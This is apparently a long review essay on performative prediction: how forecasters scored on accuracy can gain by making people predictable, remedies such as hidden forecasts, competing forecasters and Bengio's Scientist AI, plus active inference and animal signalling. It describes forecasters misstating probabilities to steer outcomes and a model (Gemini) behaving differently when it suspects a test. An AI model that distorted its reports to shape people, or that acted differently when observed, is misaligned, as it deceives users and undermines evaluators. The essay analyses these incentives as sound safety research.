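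*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) describes an agent of this general kind that a computer can run. The agent uses a sequence model, a network that learns to continue a record of events. The model first trains on 200,000 records of random strategies playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and learns to predict actions, observations and rewards. To choose a move, the agent simulates the next 15 rounds and favours the moves with the best simulated results. The designers then add records of the agent's games to the data and retrain the model, so it also learns to predict the agent's own play.

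### Must a capable agent contain a model of people?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent must have a predictive model of its environment, or world model, if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. A world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. Researchers also use the term for several other kinds of model, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

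The proof recovers the estimate from the agent's choices. Imagine that the scheduling assistant must choose between two goals. One is to send *n* requests and get at most *k* replies, and the other is to send *n* requests and get more than *k*. A competent assistant picks the goal that is more likely to succeed. As *k* rises, it switches from the second goal to the first, and the value of *k* at the switch, divided by *n*, reveals the reply rate on which it is in effect acting. Suppose that on every goal with up to *n* steps the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the recovered probability is then at most

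√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If an agent fails only when failure is unavoidable (δ = 0) and the true probability is 0.5, the limit is 0.10 when *n* is 51 and 0.05 when *n* is 201. Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model grew more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

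They prove that a myopic agent need not contain such a model. It only has to know which action is most likely to work immediately, and the probabilities can't be determined from its choices. So a system that picks the reply a user will like best right now could do so without modeling what the user will do next.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they observe only in part, provided that δ is below one half. The extension to partly observed environments matters here because nobody observes another person's beliefs directly, but it assumes that the agent's goals refer to the hidden states. Cifuentes notes that an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden world if its goals refer only to observations. For example, an assistant that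 aims to get a meeting confirmed has to predict confirmations, but it would need to know something about intentions if its goal were for the recipient to sincerely intend to come.

All these theorems also assume that the environment's rules stay fixed and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Neither assumption fits people well. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) explains that other agents keep changing their strategies, and that the number of combinations to consider grows rapidly with the number of agents. Treating a person's memories as part of the state could formally restore fixed rules, but the number of states would then be enormous, and the agent could not get back to some of them, because a person who has discovered a deception does not return to never having known about it.

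Engineers who build teams of artificial agents face the same difficulty. According to the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), simple prediction treats changes caused by an agent's partners as noise. One paper in the volume adds an explicit model of the partners to the agent's model of the environment. *MetaMind* (2026) reports that most methods for inferring others' goals and beliefs must be given the number of agents and their roles in advance, so they need further training to work with new partners.

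The theorems therefore make it likely that a versatile agent that works with people for long periods has some way to predict what they will do. They do not prove that the agent represents what people think. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that a model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### What language models seem to know about their users and themselves

We might expect language models to model people, because they learn from human writing and developers then train them to satisfy users. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) reviews tests of "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Researchers gave language models tasks from psychology, such as working out what a character with a false belief will do, or recognising irony, indirect requests and social blunders. The models sometimes outscored people, but their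 scores varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. Training models to follow instructions improved their scores, perhaps because it rewards communication that takes the other person into account.

These tests date from 2023 and 2024, so the mixed scores are weak evidence of the limits of current models. The effect of instruction training is more informative because it suggests that training a model to be helpful also makes it better at attributing mental states. Still, a correct answer about a character in a story doesn't show that a model keeps track of what its own user believes.

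Better evidence would come from inside the network. Richens and colleagues describe how researchers studying models that play board games train a probe to map the network's internal activity to the state of the board. The researchers then alter that activity to see whether the moves change to match. They can use the same technique to look for an estimate of a user's age or expertise. But because they train the probe on labelled examples, it may be unclear whether the knowledge was in the network or in the probe.

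Language models can also predict themselves to some extent. Ward describes experiments in which they predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, apparently using information that was not in their training data. Other models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Models trained to make risky decisions could describe this tendency, although the training examples never mentioned it. The argument requires these abilities, but the experiments do not show models using them to work out what people expect.

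More recent evidence comes from models that recognise when they are being tested, since this involves guessing what the people who wrote the prompt are trying to find out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied cases in which Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that a scenario was artificial. Gemini often behaved unethically anyway, and how often varied with what it took the scenario to be. It tended to avoid the unethical option if it suspected a trap, but might treat that option as the expected move if it thought it was solving a puzzle. The team sorted the cases by Gemini's written reasoning, so the comparison shows that its reading of people's intentions and its behaviour vary together, but not that one causes the other.

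A position that emerged in 2026 treats this as a sign that language models are entirely self-predictors. On this view, a model infers which world best fits the prompt and produces the text that belongs in that world. It has no underlying utility function. An action is a prediction that comes true because the system makes it, such as "I grab that glass of water". A goal is a predicted outcome that depends on the system's actions, such as being hydrated. The view also holds that training models to meet users' expectations pushes them to represent those expectations, and therefore to represent themselves. It resembles active inference, a theory that minds act to make their predictions come true.

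The position explains why Gemini's behaviour would change with how it interprets the situation, which is puzzling if the model has stable preferences about outcomes. But a system trained on rewards could behave in the same way if it had learned that people want different things in a game than at work. Self-prediction is also compatible with having a utility function, since the agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe predict themselves and maximise reward. Supporters acknowledge that the position still lacks a full mathematical model and a good account of long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

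### Could an agent manage without modelling individuals?

The simplest alternative is trial and error. The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can respond to it directly without building a representation of it. The scheduling assistant could try a few months with reminders and a few months without, observe a success rate of 0.65 with them and 0.70 without, and drop them without any theory of why they failed. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent that learns to do well at many long tasks this way will still acquire a model, encoded in its choices. Their argument doesn't cover an assistant with a single narrow task. Even for such an assistant, though, trial and error can be misleading when people are learning too. In the first week of the trial, people would not yet expect reminders, so the assistant would observe a success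 rate near 0.85 and might keep a policy that later does worse.

An agent can also rely on averages. To decide about reminders, the assistant needs to know what share of people would answer the first request under each policy. Knowing about individuals helps only if they differ in a way that changes the best action. Suppose that half of the assistant's contacts are regulars who learn to expect reminders, and half deal with it only once. Reminding nobody succeeds with probability 0.70, and reminding everybody with probability (0.65 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.75. Reminding only the one-time contacts gives (0.70 + 0.85) / 2 = 0.775. Telling the two groups apart therefore raises the probability of success by 0.025 over reminding everybody, and the assistant can do it with a list of past contacts, without a theory of anyone's mind. Individual modelling should help more in long negotiations or close collaboration,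 where people's responses differ more and each response matters more.

Shared norms can remove much of the remaining need for prediction. If the assistant announces that it sends exactly one request, and keeps to this, people know what to expect and the assistant does not have to work out what each of them believes. Drivers who keep to the same side of the road coordinate with strangers in the same way. An agent still has to predict that it and others will follow the rule, but this is far easier than modelling each person. Even the ideal agents in the paper by Meulemans and colleagues depend on something like a norm, because these agents share a predictor that makes their expectations consistent in advance. The paper leaves open how agents could reach consistent expectations without a shared predictor.

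Norms give less guidance in new situations, and they break down easily when someone can gain by violating them. An assistant that has promised to send only one request could still reach 0.85 by sending a reminder. The gain lasts only until people stop believing the promise, so it is most dependable for an agent that keeps meeting new people who cannot find out how it treated the others.

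## Can a forecaster score better by making people easier to predict?

People read forecasts and act on them, so a forecaster may score better if its forecasts make people easier to predict, as happens with the recommender and its users. This may be true even of a pure forecaster, which is scored only on accuracy and, unlike the scheduling assistant, doesn't need people to confirm meetings or do anything else.

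The AI researcher Abram Demski explored this possibility in his 2019 short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*. A company builds a machine to answer questions about the future and trains it only to reduce its prediction errors. The staff realise that people will invest and vote based on its answers, which helps make those answers true. The narrator imagines lasting oppression that arises without malice, because it is easy to predict. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* lists the problems the story raises, including self-fulfilling prophecies and a nudge towards predictability.

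### Why extreme probabilities score better

A common way to grade forecasts is by squared error. Suppose that an event has probability *p* and a forecaster announces *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right measures how far the announced probability *q* is from the true probability *p*, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. If the forecaster cannot affect *p*, it controls only the first term and does best by announcing *q* = *p*. A scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy is called proper.

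An honest forecaster still has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with probability 0.9, and about 0.01 for one with probability 0.99. The forecaster therefore scores better on average on near-certain events than on doubtful ones, but this makes no difference if it can't choose or influence the events it forecasts.

Now suppose that the assistant publishes a forecast of whether a team's weekly meeting will go ahead. People keep the hour free if they expect the meeting and make other plans if they doubt it, so the forecast affects whether the meeting happens. Suppose a forecast of *q* makes the true chance 0.1 + 0.8*q*. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces, called a fixed point, is 0.5, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

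| Forecast | Resulting chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from uncertainty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2500 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.0025 | 0.21 | 0.2125 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.09 | 0.1000 |

The honest forecast has the worst score, with an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster that announces that the meeting is certain to happen overstates the chance by 0.1, but people then behave so uniformly that the expected loss falls to 0.10. Announcing that the meeting is certain not to happen gives the same expected loss, so the forecaster gains by making the team predictable, whether or not the team meets.

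Developers train language models with a different proper scoring rule, the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for ruling out something that then happens. This deters claims of certainty but does not solve most of the problem. Under this rule, the best forecasts in the example are about 0.96 and 0.04, but forecasting 0.96 produces a true chance of only 0.87.

The result depends on how closely people follow the forecast. If a change of one unit in the forecast moves the true chance by *s*, and the fixed point stays at 0.5, the expected loss is

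0.25 + (1 − 2*s*)(*q* − 0.5)²

Extreme forecasts score best only if *s* is above one half. If people respond more weakly, or react against the forecast (negative *s*), the honest forecast scores best.

A milder distortion requires much less influence. Suppose the fixed point is 0.3 and *s* is 0.25, so the true chance is 0.225 + 0.25*q*. An honest forecast of 0.3 then has an expected loss of 0.21. Announcing 0.2 instead lowers the chance to 0.275 and the expected loss to 0.205. The forecaster gains only 0.005, but its forecast is off by 0.075.

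The distortion can also benefit people. Suppose the self-consistent forecast of a burglary is 0.3 and *s* is −0.5 because police patrol more where the forecast is high. The best-scoring forecast is then 0.35, which overstates the danger, and the extra patrols bring the true chance down to 0.275. The lower chance makes the outcome easier to predict, so the forecaster scores better and the residents are safer.

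### Changing the scoring rule

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that no scoring rule rewards honesty in general when forecasts affect outcomes. For every strictly proper rule, people could respond in ways that create a single honest fixed point but let a different forecast score better. If the response is a randomly chosen smooth function that meets some mild conditions, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range.

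Under squared-error scoring, the penalty for a small misstatement near a fixed point grows with the square of the misstatement. The gain from moving people towards a more predictable state grows in direct proportion to the misstatement, so a sufficiently small one nearly always improves the forecaster's score. A fixed point at exactly 0.5 is an exception, because small moves away from 0.5 barely reduce uncertainty.

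Oesterheld and colleagues also show that, under squared error with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most *s* times the forecast's distance from 0.5. The forecast of 0.2 in the earlier example differs by exactly this maximum, 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10.

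For questions with only two outcomes, special scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes. But these rules penalize the same mistake exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might forecast badly where the penalty is small. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can remove the error, and the best achievable bound on it shrinks only in proportion to the forecaster's influence.

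Even an honest forecaster may be able to choose between several accurate forecasts. In another example from the paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Under squared error, their expected losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The forecaster therefore has a reason to avoid 60%, but its score gives it no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance.

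### Forecasters that learn from past outcomes

These results describe a forecaster that knows how people will respond and chooses its forecast accordingly. Most machine-learning systems instead fit a model to past data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced two standards for judging such models when their predictions affect what they predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss on the outcomes that it brings about itself. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on those same outcomes. Write L(*q*, *p*) for the expected loss from announcing *q* when the chance is *p*, and *f*(*q*) for the chance that results from announcing *q*. Then

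optimal forecast: the *q* that minimises L(*q*, *f*(*q*))

stable forecast: a *q*\* such that *q* = *q*\* minimises L(*q*, *f*(*q*\*))

An optimal forecaster accounts for its effect on people when choosing a forecast, whereas a stable one takes people's current behaviour as given. In the meeting example, forecasts of 0 and 1 are optimal and 0.5 is stable.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the process as two repeating steps: engineers fit a model, and its release then changes the data. Suppose they retrain the meeting forecaster by setting each new forecast to the frequency of meetings under the last one. Starting from 0.9, the forecasts run 0.82, 0.756, 0.705 and so on. Their distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth each time. The forecaster settles at 0.5, which has the worst score available, because no step in its training compares the outcomes that different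 forecasts would produce.

Other learning methods also end at stable points. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for any algorithm that learns as data arrives and whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, connects such results to an old dispute in economics. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing them can make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon and others proved that there are forecasts that stay accurate once published, and Perdomo shows that algorithms can find them efficiently without knowing in advance how people respond. Perdomo also constructs a case much like the meeting example, in which an almost perfectly calibrated forecast has the highest possible loss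 and forecasts of 0 or 1 have the lowest.

The two standards can also treat groups of people differently. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecaster predicts outcomes for two groups. If the groups' chances are 0.7 and 0.3 without the forecaster's influence, and each chance moves by a quarter of the distance between the forecast and 0.5, the stable forecasts are about 0.77 and 0.23, and they are accurate. The optimal forecasts, which score best, are 0.9 and 0.1. They exaggerate the difference between the groups and so widen it, moving the true chances to 0.8 and 0.2.

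Retraining doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive-care unit that gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the system forecasts 90%, these patients get the extra care and 20% die, so retraining lowers the forecast. The next patients then get no extra care and 90% die, so retraining raises the forecast again. A forecaster that optimises its score would announce exactly 70%, because that is the highest forecast that doesn't trigger the extra care, and it is fairly close to the 90% death rate that follows.

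A stable forecaster can still change how people behave. In the bank example, retraining moves any starting forecast above 60% towards 90% and any below 60% towards 10%. Depositors then behave more uniformly, although no part of the system searches for that result. Demski gives an example involving one person in a comment on John Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic*. Someone repeatedly asks a machine to predict what they will do, and often does what it predicts. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions reinforce it.

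### Would a system find the incentive?

Maxwell argues in a post that a predictor need not notice that it can influence people. Its model of the world may include a machine that makes forecasts without identifying that machine as itself. It would then have no reason to look for answers that come true because it gives them. One commenter replied that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to predict its own predictions. Maxwell answered that training data usually contains nothing about the system being trained.

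In a second reply, Lukas Finnveden identifies a more important factor, which is how developers train the system. If they grade it on outcomes that its own forecasts have affected, a version that happens to find self-fulfilling answers will score better, and training will favour it. If they train it only on outcomes it could not affect and then freeze it, the behaviour probably won't develop. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive is present in both cases, but the second kind of training hides it.

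Hudson lists four ways a system could still come to exploit the incentive. First, it may search possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score. Second, competition may favour it over rival systems, as when developers keep whichever version proved most accurate after release. In simulations, learners under similar selection have shifted their own data. Third, habits learned from historical data may carry over to a setting where the system has influence. Fourth, developers may adopt a training method that does not work by making small corrections to past errors. None of these requires anyone to want the influence, but ordinary training on old records involves only the third, if any.

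### Do forecasts move people?

The incentive matters little unless people respond to forecasts, and the meeting example assumed a very strong response. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested the effect of AI predictions in four online studies with 1,305 participants, run from February 2025 to March 2026. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A held $1, Box B held either $3 or nothing, and each participant could take both boxes or only Box B. An AI system had supposedly predicted the choice, and the experimenters had put $3 in Box B only if it predicted that the participant would take only Box B. Participants knew that their choice could not change the contents.

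Taking both boxes always earns $1 more, but 41% of participants in the first study took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second study, the figures were 42–45% with the AI and 15.3% with a random device. Across both studies, the AI framing multiplied the odds of taking only Box B by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70).

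Naito and Shirado think that the AI moved people towards evidential reasoning, the kind that leads an agent to cooperate with its twin in the prisoner's dilemma. But someone reasoning this way would leave the dollar only if they expected the predictor to be right more than two-thirds of the time, since 3*a* exceeds 1 + 3(1 − *a*) only when the accuracy *a* is above 2/3. Participants in the second study put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and the estimates of those who left the dollar did not differ significantly from those of participants who took it. Many of those who left it must therefore have had some other reason or have calculated only roughly.

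The effect also occurs when a human makes the prediction. In a third study, which used imagined situations such as whether to attend a second job interview, participants gave up the sure benefit in 26.7% of choices when an AI had made the prediction, 36.6% when a human expert had made it, and 10.6% when there was no prediction.

These results show that people can change their behaviour merely because they think a system has predicted it. Participants did not see the prediction before choosing, so the results do not show that people do whatever a system forecasts. The experimenters had also fixed the AI's answers in advance, so it made no actual predictions, and it had no score to improve.

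The fourth study comes closer to a feedback loop. Participants made the choice five times and learned the AI's prediction after each round. For half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, and for the other half, that they would take both boxes. Its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the gain came mainly from the group for whom the AI always predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty for them, so a simpler explanation for much of the gain is that they learned from their earnings alone to take Box A as well.

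Outside the laboratory, forecasts most clearly change outcomes when an institution acts on them. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges a borrower more because its model predicts default, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo's later paper mentions school counsellors who give extra attention to students with low predicted chances of success. In such cases, the forecast can change what happens to a person even if they never see it.

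*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects several other cases. Confident forecasts that Hillary Clinton would win in 2016 may have kept some of her supporters at home. A grim forecast for Ebola in Sierra Leone in 2014–15 may have helped contain the disease. Both effects are plausible, but it is hard to know what would have happened without the forecasts. There is better evidence of intent for traders on the betting site PredictIt, who invented opinion polls to fool other traders and the media. But they had money at stake, and the fake polls were separate from their forecasts.

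A reader of that collection adds a more ordinary example. A grocery store orders just enough stock to meet its sales forecast. If twice as many customers come as expected, the store sells out, and its sales match the forecast exactly. Turning customers away made sales predictable, but a manager who looks only at forecast accuracy would see nothing wrong.

### Competing forecasters

Forecasts mostly affect outcomes through people's responses, so one remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible response. The intensive-care unit could ask how likely a patient is to die with extra care and without it. But the forecaster can then lie to steer the decision. If it honestly answers 20% with extra care and 90% without, the hospital provides the care and the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely answers 95% with extra care, the hospital doesn't provide it and the expected loss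 falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each one on how much better it does than the others. If two forecasters both tell this lie, the hospital withholds the care, each has a loss of 0.09, and their relative scores are zero. Both benefit equally from the death rate being easy to predict, so neither gains an advantage. If one of them tells the truth instead, the hospital provides the care, because it acts on the most favourable forecast for each option. The honest forecaster's loss is then 0.16 and the liar's is 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.7225, which puts the honest one ahead by 0.5625.

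Hudson proves that under this arrangement the decision-maker always takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth, and that zero-sum scoring rules like this one are the only symmetric rules that can achieve this. Designers would therefore have to build the competition deliberately, because ordinary training will not produce it.

Hudson also trained small models to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, in a simulation that rewarded them for swaying the decision. Without competition, the models became more accurate about the action the decision-maker chose but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Competition prevented this, and it also made models that had already learned to sway the decision do so less.

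The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which real systems do not. The basic form of the method also gives forecasters only a weak reason to be honest about options that the decision-maker rejects. The method's success depends, too, on how finely the options are divided. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, a forecaster can still influence what they order there. The method therefore suits a hospital choosing between two treatments better than a published economic forecast, to which millions of people respond in ways that nobody could list.

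### Forecasts that nobody reads

A simpler remedy is to score a forecaster only on events that its forecasts cannot have affected. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on AI "oracles", systems that only answer questions, took this approach. In a version proposed by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke in 2017, a random device sometimes hides the forecast from everyone until the outcome is known, and the system is scored only on those occasions. A hidden forecast has no influence on the outcome, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty.

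The system learns to forecast what would happen if nobody read its forecast. For the weekly meeting, this may be close enough to what happens when people do read it. If the meeting would go ahead 60% of the time without a forecast, publishing 0.6 changes the chance only to 0.58. For an epidemic, the difference could be large. A forecast that 10,000 people would die if nobody were warned would be useful because people would act on it and fewer would die, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a prediction of the actual death toll.

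The method also requires people to give up some forecasts they would have liked to read, and the occasions when forecasts are hidden have to resemble the others. It fails if the forecast reaches people by another route. For example, if several copies of a system answer similar questions, one copy's published answer may affect the event on which another copy is graded.

### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a more ambitious design called Scientist AI, which would predict what agents do without being an agent itself. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out its latest theory. The system learns from a fixed collection of statements to estimate how probable other statements are. The training data separates facts from claims, so "this person wrote that the bank is safe" does not count as "the bank is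 safe". The system should then learn to explain what people say instead of learning to imitate or please them.

The relevant requirement is that training be "consequence-invariant", meaning that developers must not reward, rank or select a predictor because of what happens after they deploy it. For example, they must not choose between two saved versions by checking which was more accurate after release, because this would favour a version that had made the world easier to predict. They can add new outcomes to the data only for a later training run.

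The predictor can still treat publication as an action and estimate what would follow from each possible announcement. In the meeting example, it would report that announcing *q* leads to a chance of 0.1 + 0.8*q*. A separate program, whose rules people can inspect, would then look for a self-consistent forecast and publish 0.5. That forecast has the worst expected loss, but there is no pressure to change it because nobody trains the predictor on the result.

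Bengio and colleagues also address the possibility that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident. They prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them. *C* is the most that training can multiply this share by. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the risk would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false reassurances, and that *C* is modest because training never rewards harmful consequences. These arguments are about a design, and no one has measured either number in a working system.

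The guarantee is also limited to harms that a predictor could hardly cause by chance, so it offers less assurance about a mild, gradual narrowing of how people behave. It does not cover interacting predictors or agents built on top of a predictor. Later training data may also include outcomes that earlier forecasts helped to cause. If the data records which forecast people saw, the predictor can learn how they respond to it. Without that record, the process is ordinary retraining, and the forecasts may settle on whatever outcomes the early ones happened to encourage.

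When several forecasts would each come true, the inspectable program has to pick one. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it favour the safer option, which for the bank would mean announcing a 10% chance of a run instead of 90%. This makes the choice visible, but the forecast still influences depositors. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) proposes that the system answer with a set of values instead of choosing one. The paper proves that such an answer always exists, remains correct after publication, and reduces to a single number when the forecast has no effect on the outcome. One variant treats all the self-fulfilling values equally. For the bank, its answer would have to cover both 10% and 90%, which would be little help to someone deciding whether to withdraw their savings.

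## Do minds that run on prediction shape the minds around them?

Scoring a forecaster on accuracy can give it a reason to make people predictable, but designers can change the scoring. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, implies that a similar reason is built into minds in general. According to the theory, a brain constantly predicts what it will sense, and perception and action both serve to reduce the error in its predictions. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can reduce the error by revising the expectation or by putting on a jumper.

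Much of what people see and hear comes from other people, who are therefore a major source of prediction error. A predictive mind can reduce that error by learning what others are like or by changing what they do. This seems to give it a reason to model and influence people, even if it wants nothing else from them.

### Goals as predictions

*Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) explains that an active inference agent represents both its preferences and its beliefs as probabilities. To choose what to do, the agent supposes that it has reached its goal and infers which actions most probably led there.

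Suppose the scheduling assistant works this way, and its goal is a prediction that 90% of people will confirm their meetings. The surprise of an outcome, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it, so a confirmation carries 0.15 bits and a failure to confirm carries 3.32. The table shows the average surprise if the assistant keeps its prediction of 90%, and if it revises the prediction to match what people do.

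| What happens | Prediction stays at 90% | Prediction matches the facts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% confirm | 1.42 bits | 0.97 bits |
| 80% confirm | 0.79 bits | 0.72 bits |
| The assistant contacts nobody and nobody confirms | 3.32 bits | 0 bits |

A goal is a prediction that the agent doesn't revise. If the assistant's goal is for 90% of people to confirm and only 60% do, it can reduce its surprise only by getting more of them to confirm. If the 90% figure were an ordinary belief, the assistant would soon lower it to fit the evidence.

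### The dark-room objection

The bottom row of the table raises a well-known problem. An agent that can revise all its predictions can eliminate surprise by contacting nobody and expecting nothing. Similarly, an animal that only wanted to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, yet animals play and explore.

Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this objection in a 2012 article written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist and the theory's main architect, replies that surprise depends on an agent's model. Agents minimise H(*s* | *m*), their average surprise given a model *m*, rather than H(*s*), the variability of the sensations *s* themselves, which a dark room minimises. Most animals have evolved models that predict food, light and movement, so they find a dark room surprising and leave it. Cave-dwelling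 species, whose models predict darkness, stay. In the same way, an assistant that holds its prediction at 90% gets its worst result, 3.32 bits of surprise, by contacting nobody.

Built-in expectations explain why an animal leaves the dark room, but not why it explores. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) treats these as separate questions. The usual explanation for exploration is that an agent that plans ahead also considers how much uncertainty an action would resolve. It turns on the light because doing so will help it predict what is in the room.

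This reply makes the theory very flexible. Thornton, the information theorist, complains that if the agent can have any model at all, the theory seems true by definition. Clark, the philosopher, accepts Friston's answer but points out that minimising surprise is compatible with an enormous range of lifestyles, so the principle alone is little help in predicting what a particular creature will do. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the theory needs an independent source of goals, because otherwise it would be a miraculous coincidence that the false predictions that drive people to act are mostly of pleasant and useful things.

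Whether such an agent has a reason to influence people therefore depends mostly on its preferences. An assistant whose fixed predictions are about confirmations has a reason to make people confirm, but this is the ordinary reason any agent has when its goal depends on people, restated in terms of probability. If none of its fixed predictions depend on people, it can deal with people by learning about them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* reaches a similar result for agents in general. Active inference leads an agent to accurate beliefs about its environment, and if the agent has preferences, it also seeks out the observations it prefers.

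Nor does minimising surprise always favour uniformity. One version of the theory has the agent minimise the gap between *q*, the outcomes it expects to bring about, and *p*, the outcomes it prefers:

Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*) = −H(*q*) − Σ *q* log *p*

The term −H(*q*) falls as outcomes become more varied, so the agent does best when it gets what it prefers and also keeps its options open. In *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) tested this idea with a simple choice between two options and found that it explained people's decisions better than maximising value alone. Such an agent would not necessarily want the people around it to settle into a narrow routine.

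The objection does less to weaken the reason to model people. Friston remarks that a social agent's model of the world must include other people and their models of the agent. Curiosity strengthens this reason, because there is much about people that an agent doesn't know and could learn. Curiosity can also lead to modest influence, since an agent can learn how someone responds to pressure by applying some.

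### Signals and manipulation in animals

Animal behavior can show whether prediction and influence go together without commerce. In *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984), the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins argued that the two evolve together. A dog has to draw back its lips before it bites, so a rival that notices bared teeth can predict the bite and retreat in time. Once rivals do this, the dog can use their prediction to drive them away by baring its teeth without biting.

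Krebs and Dawkins use "mind-reading" to mean predicting behaviour from outward signs, and "manipulation" to mean any signal that benefits the sender by changing what the receiver does. Neither requires an animal to understand beliefs, and manipulation in this sense can be open and even helpful.

If animals often bluff, natural selection favours receivers that are harder to fool, which in turn favours more persuasive signals. Krebs and Dawkins expected this contest to produce loud, repetitive and exaggerated displays. Where both sides gain from communicating, they expected signals to become quiet and low-effort, because the receiver is already looking out for them. A bee that dances to tell its nestmates where to find flowers, for example, has no resistance to overcome.

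The argument plausibly explains how creatures that predict one another come to influence one another. It also suggests a limit to that influence, since receivers will eventually stop responding to a signal if responding harms them on average. People can learn to ignore a machine's messages much faster than a species can evolve, but a machine can also change its messages faster, so we can't infer from the animal cases whether people would keep up.

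### Did social life produce large brains?

If predicting others is valuable, we might expect social animals to have evolved more capacity for it. Alison Jolly and Nicholas Humphrey proposed in the 1960s and 1970s that primates owe their intelligence mainly to the demands of living with one another. The "Machiavellian" version of this social intelligence hypothesis emphasises political scheming, while another version, the social brain hypothesis, emphasises keeping a group together. Early support for the social brain hypothesis came from findings that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain.

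DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) cast doubt on this in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They used a much larger sample of primates than earlier researchers and an updated evolutionary tree, and they controlled for body size. Fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones, while several measures of social life did not predict brain size. One explanation is that a fruit-eater has to remember where scattered trees are and when their fruit ripens. Another is that fruit supplies the energy a large brain needs.

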